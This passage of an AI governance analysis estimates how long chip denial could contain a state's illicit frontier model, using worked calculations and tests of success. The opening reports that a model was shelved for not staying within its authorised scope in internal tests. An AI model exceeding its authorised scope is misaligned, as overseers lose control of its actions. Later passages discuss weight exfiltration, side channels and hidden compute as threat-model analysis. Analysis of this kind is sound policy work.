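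OpenAI shelved the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned public release in October. According to Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders had a successor within weeks of the planned release, as Epoch AI was already testing GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Because the problem was the model's own behaviour, the delay is weak evidence of how quickly defenders can repair potential targets. No count of repairs comparable to Anthropic's seems to exist for either Astra model.

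### Limits of the nuclear analogy

The small American nuclear stockpile of the 1940s is weak evidence that exclusive possession of a model would be harmless, unless the violator is short of chips. Uranium suitable for bombs is scarce. Iran's 440 kilograms would make about ten weapons, and each can be used only once. By contrast, a violator can run the same model weights any number of times, in as many copies as its chips allow.

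Uranium also can't be copied, so a strike that destroyed half of Iran's stock would halve the number of bombs Iran could build from it, whereas a violator who lost half the copies of a model's weights could replace them within hours. Iran's surviving stock needs more work, too, before it can go into a weapon. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, argued after the strikes that Iran could not build a bomb without a plant to turn uranium into metal. Finished weights need no such step, so the six months gained in Iran are a poor guide to how much time bombing a data centre would gain.

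The third difference is that an illicit model loses its advantage if others overtake it during a delay, which can make delay more valuable for AI. Uranium that Iran enriched in 2025 will be just as usable in 2035, so a delay does not weaken a weapon made from it. But while an agreement stops lawful developers from advancing the frontier, an illicit model holds its relative value much as uranium does.

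The AI cases have a different weakness as precedents, because the owner chose to wait. Anthropic let defenders use the model and tried to keep the details of flaws private until maintainers had patched them. A violator would do neither, so defenders would have to search with their own models, without knowing which flaws the violator had found. Anthropic's reason for its new deadlines suggests that they would still find some of the same flaws, but probably fewer if an agreement had kept their models well behind the violator's.

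Defenders might also work faster than they did in 2026. A government that knew a hostile state had such a model could pay for fixes, order companies to install them, or disconnect systems that nobody could repair in time. Most of Anthropic's open-source reports went to maintainers who were under no such pressure. But Anthropic's partners were able to start before any known attacker had a comparable model. If a violation is discovered late, the violator may have been using its model for weeks before defenders begin.

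## Deciding whether containment has succeeded: a worked estimate

A few months of delay can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on what else changes in that time. A government that has just discovered a finished illicit model has to act before it knows how much a delay will help. But it can estimate how long the violator will stay ahead and how long a response can delay the use it fears.

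### The procedure

1. Name the feared use, and state how much hardware and how large a lead it requires. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it could only help to build a harmful successor, or if somebody could modify it to do harm. The list should therefore go beyond what the model can do today.
2. Estimate L, the violator's lead in months on the day training ended.
3. Set p, the lawful side's pace. It is about 1 for laboratories that are racing and 0 for laboratories that have halted. If they will restart, add the date and the pace they can reach.
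4. Estimate v, the violator's pace, before and after the response. It depends on the violator's hardware share f, the speed-up s that the model gives its research, and the return to hardware ε (v = s × f^ε).
5. Work out the gap on the day the response takes effect, and from that the time to parity.
6. Work out how long the response can hold off the feared use, and compare the two results.

Investigators can easily set f too low by missing chips. By Epoch AI's median estimate, chips smuggled into China account for about a third of the country's computing power, and records of legal sales would not show them. Suppose a violator has 30% as much hardware as the lawful side, and a third of it is unrecorded. Removing every recorded chip would still leave the violator with 10% as much as the lawful side.

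### A worked case

These inputs are illustrative. The violator's lead is six months when training ends. A response takes effect three months later and cuts the violator's research hardware from 30% of the lawful side's to 5%. Research goes twice as fast with the illicit model as with lawful models (s = 2), and ε is 0.5. The feared use is a cyber campaign against many networks at once, which would need all the hardware the violator had before the response.

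v before the response = 2 × 0.30^0.5 = 1.095

v after the response = 2 × 0.05^0.5 = 0.447

| Lawful side | Gap when the response takes effect | Change in the gap per month | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stopped (p = 1) | 6 + 3 × (1.095 − 1) = 6.29 months | 0.447 − 1 = −0.553 | 6.29 / 0.553 = 11.4 months |
| Halted, restarts with the response (p = 0, then 1) | 6 + 3 × 1.095 = 9.29 months | −0.553 | 9.29 / 0.553 = 16.8 months |
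| Stays halted (p = 0) | 9.29 months | +0.447 | never |

These times are counted from the day of the response. Counting from the end of training adds three months to the time to parity. In the restart case, the lawful side takes six months to match the original illicit model and another 10.8 months to catch up with its successors. If the campaign needs a lead of at least three months to be decisive, the danger passes sooner, after 5.9 months if the lawful side never stopped and 11.4 months if it restarts.

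With s = 10, the violator's pace is 2.24 even after the response has cut the hardware by five-sixths. Its lead still grows by 1.24 months every month if the lawful side is racing at full speed, and by 2.24 months if the lawful side has halted.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time in the restart case, where the starting answer is 16.8 months.

| Input | Better for containment | Time to parity | Worse for containment | Time to parity |
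|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead when training ends | 3 months | 11.4 months | 12 months | 27.7 months |
| Time before the response | 1 month | 12.8 months | 6 months | 22.7 months |
| Hardware left | 2.5% | 13.6 months | 10% | 25.3 months |
| Return to hardware (ε) | 0.7 | 11.4 months | 0.3 | 54.8 months |
| Speed-up (s) | 1 | 9.8 months | 4 | 119 months |
| Lawful pace after restart (p) | 1.8 | 6.9 months | 0.5 | 176 months |

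The pace p and the speed-up s matter most, because either can extend the wait from months to years or prevent parity altogether. A one-month error in L changes the estimated wait by only 1.8 months. The lawful governments largely choose p and can observe it, but s is the greatest unknown. At s = 4 the wait is almost ten years, and above about 4.5 parity is never reached.

The calculation also holds s fixed, although a model's advantage over lawful models should shrink as they catch up. If each index point of lead raised research productivity by 9%, the rough figure derived earlier, parity would come after 15.8 months, which is close to the simpler calculation's result. At 15% per point, parity would never come, because the lead would be too large by the time the response took effect.

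Better evidence on s and ε would therefore be more useful than a better estimate of L. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI systems do. They also want to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Such reports would cover only lawful models, but they would show how a given amount of automation affects the pace of research. If investigators obtained a copy of the illicit model, they could measure s more directly by comparing how researchers perform on the same tasks with that model and with a lawful one.

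### How long the response holds

The response leaves the violator with a sixth of its original hardware. That limit weakens over time because the hardware needed to run a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. The table gives the delay in months if the violator gets no new chips.

| Hardware the use needs | r = 3 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the original hardware | 19.6 | 13.4 | 9.3 |
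| A third of it | 7.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| A sixth or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the central rate of r = 3, the full campaign is delayed by 19.6 months, which is longer than the time to parity whether the lawful side never stopped or stopped and then restarts. At r = 5, the delay is long enough only if the lawful side never stopped, and at the cautious planning rate of r = 10, it is too short in both cases. A campaign that needed only a third of the hardware could begin before parity at every rate in the table.

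### Four tests of success

A government could count containment as a success if the delay

- outlasts the violator's lead,
- outlasts the repair of the likely targets,
- lasts until the agreement is restored or replaced, or
- can be renewed at a bearable cost.

Whether containment outlasts the lead is the easiest test to calculate, and a government can pass it without the violator's cooperation. The test suits uses that depend on being ahead, such as dominating a rival's networks, but it applies poorly to mass destruction, because having an equally good model does not make a population immune to a virus.

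Repairing the targets protects them no matter who holds the model, and it can work even while lawful laboratories stay halted. Chan and colleagues think defence might keep up with attack in cyber security, since both can move at the speed of AI systems. Defence is harder in biology. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Repairing software can also be slow. At the 2026 pace of about 100 flaws a month, clearing a backlog like Anthropic's would take about 45 months. To finish in 19.6 months, defenders would have to patch about 230 a month.

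Holding out for a restored agreement fits the agreement's purpose. Scher and colleagues intend theirs to last until the conditions surrounding AI development are no longer catastrophically dangerous, which winning a race would not achieve. But the original terms would not be enough once a finished model exists. At a minimum, Barnett would monitor what the developer runs and keep watching for weights leaving its sites. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons design or AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. Astral Codex Ten reports that the technology to monitor data centres under Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. A delay of 19.6 months might just cover that if negotiations took place at the same time.

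Renewal is the natural standard for a model that nobody can verifiably delete, because it doesn't require the danger to end by a certain date. But the response has to keep getting stronger. At r = 3, governments must cut the violator's hardware by two-thirds each year just to keep its capacity constant. A violator that started with 50,000 H100s would have about 8,300 after the response, which would have to fall to 2,800 a year later and 930 the year after. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, finding hidden capacity is the part of enforcement most likely to break down as thresholds fall, and existing detection methods struggle with small facilities.

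The 19.6-month delay passes some of these tests and fails others.

| Test | Lawful side restarts | Lawful side stays halted |
|---|---|---|
| Outlasts the lead | Passes by 2.8 months | Fails, since parity never comes |
| Outlasts repair, at the 2026 pace | Fails by about 25 months | Fails by about 25 months |
| Lasts until the agreement is restored or replaced | Fails unless the race ends in a new agreement | Passes if monitoring and a new text are ready in time |
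| Can be renewed | Passes while inspectors can find enough of the remaining chips | The same |

A restart can achieve parity and still defeat the purpose of the agreement. In the worked case, when the two sides reach parity, both have models 16.8 months of racing progress beyond the frontier that the agreement had frozen. *Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates the possible danger with a scenario in which the chance of catastrophe is 2.3% if both countries respect a 36-month pause and 80% if they race from the start.

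The contrast depends heavily on the assumption that the first country to develop AI better than human experts in every field ends the danger from the other. For a 24-month pause, the chance is 7% with that assumption and 79% without it. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, so a government can't use them to judge how dangerous a restart would be. They do show why it should consider what the race added to the risk before counting parity as a success.

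### Signs that containment is failing

A new model from the violator is the clearest warning, and its date can be used to correct the estimate. At v = 0.447, the violator should need 13.4 months to build a model six months better than its last one. If one appears after five months, v was 1.2. Either s is about 5.4, or the violator still has 36% of the lawful side's hardware, which is more than it was thought to have before the response. In either case, the violator's lead is growing even if the lawful side is racing.

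It is worse if someone else has a copy of the model, because they can run it on their own chips, and the limit on the violator's hardware no longer limits the model's use. A one-terabyte model can be copied in just over two hours over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, and the violator in the worked case had three months. Plan A's data centres would have connections so slow that extracting the weights would take decades, but a violator is unlikely to build its own site that way.

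Tamper-proof records of the training run would not show whether containment has succeeded either. Barnett points out that someone might recover weights through side channels, the signals that hardware gives off as it works, and that a developer could do this to its own machines much more easily than an outsider could.

A warning sign that takes longer to appear is that each renewal of a pause gains less time than the last. In the example in *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries review their pause at set dates. For each date, the table shows how long a follower that started cheating then would need to catch up with the leader, if the leader kept to the pause. It also shows how many breaches inspectors must be able to find each month to keep cheating from being worthwhile.

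| Months into the pause | Time to catch up | Findings per month needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 |

The required monitoring doubles in two years, and at the prices assumed in the example, neither government would pay for more than 0.056. Gan's paper does not model repeated renewals, but notes that they could make cooperation easier because each side would have more future benefits to lose. Chip denial could also add less time with each round if seizures left fewer and better-hidden sites to find. Containment by renewal has failed once a renewal adds less time than it takes to arrange the next one.

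### The case that months are enough

After training ends, a violator still has a lot to do before it can impose anything on anyone. Chan and colleagues, who take the danger of an intelligence explosion seriously, concede that even AI systems generally superior to humans might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains for unusual materials and regulatory compliance all take time. They also think AI might surpass people in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general, which would give others time to respond. Methods may spread in the meantime and keep any one actor from dominating.

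Building a better model also takes hardware that the response has removed. Frontier training runs can last three months or more, and a run that took three months on the violator's original hardware would take 18 months on a sixth of it, longer than the 16.8 months to parity. The violator could instead keep improving its existing model, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. The limited data they cite suggest that software alone can't produce an explosion if experiments need more computation as frontier training runs grow. They also judge that productivity gains so far are too small to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close.

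If the response leaves the violator with only a small hidden remnant, the time gained may be much more than months. For comparison, the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to need a decade or more under Plan A.

This argument is strongest when the feared use requires factories or a large number of chips, and when lawful laboratories are close behind and willing to act. It also depends on s being low.

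### The case that months are not enough

Some uses are over before any response begins. In the worked case, the response starts three months after training ends, which is enough time to repeat a week-long operation on a few chips many times. The relevant delay for such a use is zero, however quickly the lawful side catches up afterwards.

The violator's progress may also speed up. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months. The result depends on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of how strongly progress responds to research effort. Their central values for three fields of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9, and progress accelerates if the value is above 1 and AI does all the research. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use this acceleration to turn a modest lead in military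 research or operations into a decisive one, and that rivals who feared this might strike first.

Suppose that after the response in the worked case, the violator's pace rose tenfold over 18 months, by the same percentage each month. Once the lawful side restarted, the lead would shrink from 9.3 months to 7.3 in the first six months and then begin to grow. The original estimate would have predicted a lead of 6.0 months at six months. The difference of about 1.3 months is within the margin of error of a model's test score, so the analyst would probably not have noticed anything wrong.

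*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a more extreme view, in which the pace of research depends only on the ability of the best AI systems once they do the research. Any gap then keeps growing, so whoever reaches that point first, even with a small lead, can never be caught. In the rule for v, this means setting ε to zero, so losing chips would not slow the violator at all. That seems too strong, because AI researchers need chips to run and to test their ideas. Chan and colleagues' calculation makes a weaker assumption, but "no other bottleneck" is hardest to believe when the violator has only 5% of the lawful side's hardware.

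The argument from permanence doesn't depend on acceleration. The weights stay usable as long as somebody has a copy, but the agreement, the embargo and the willingness to enforce them may not last. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* says that even in Plan A, the treaty is expected to fall apart eventually. Another reader asked what would keep a deal stable after someone discovers an extremely efficient method for superintelligence, since the American and Chinese governments could then each run such systems without the other knowing.

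Barnett adds that there are no clear points of no return and that governments may recognise one only after passing it, so he recommends acting early. The equivalent in a containment estimate is to plan for the highest s that the evidence can't rule out. If that value is above 4.5 in the worked case, a government can't rely on parity and has to pass one of the other tests.
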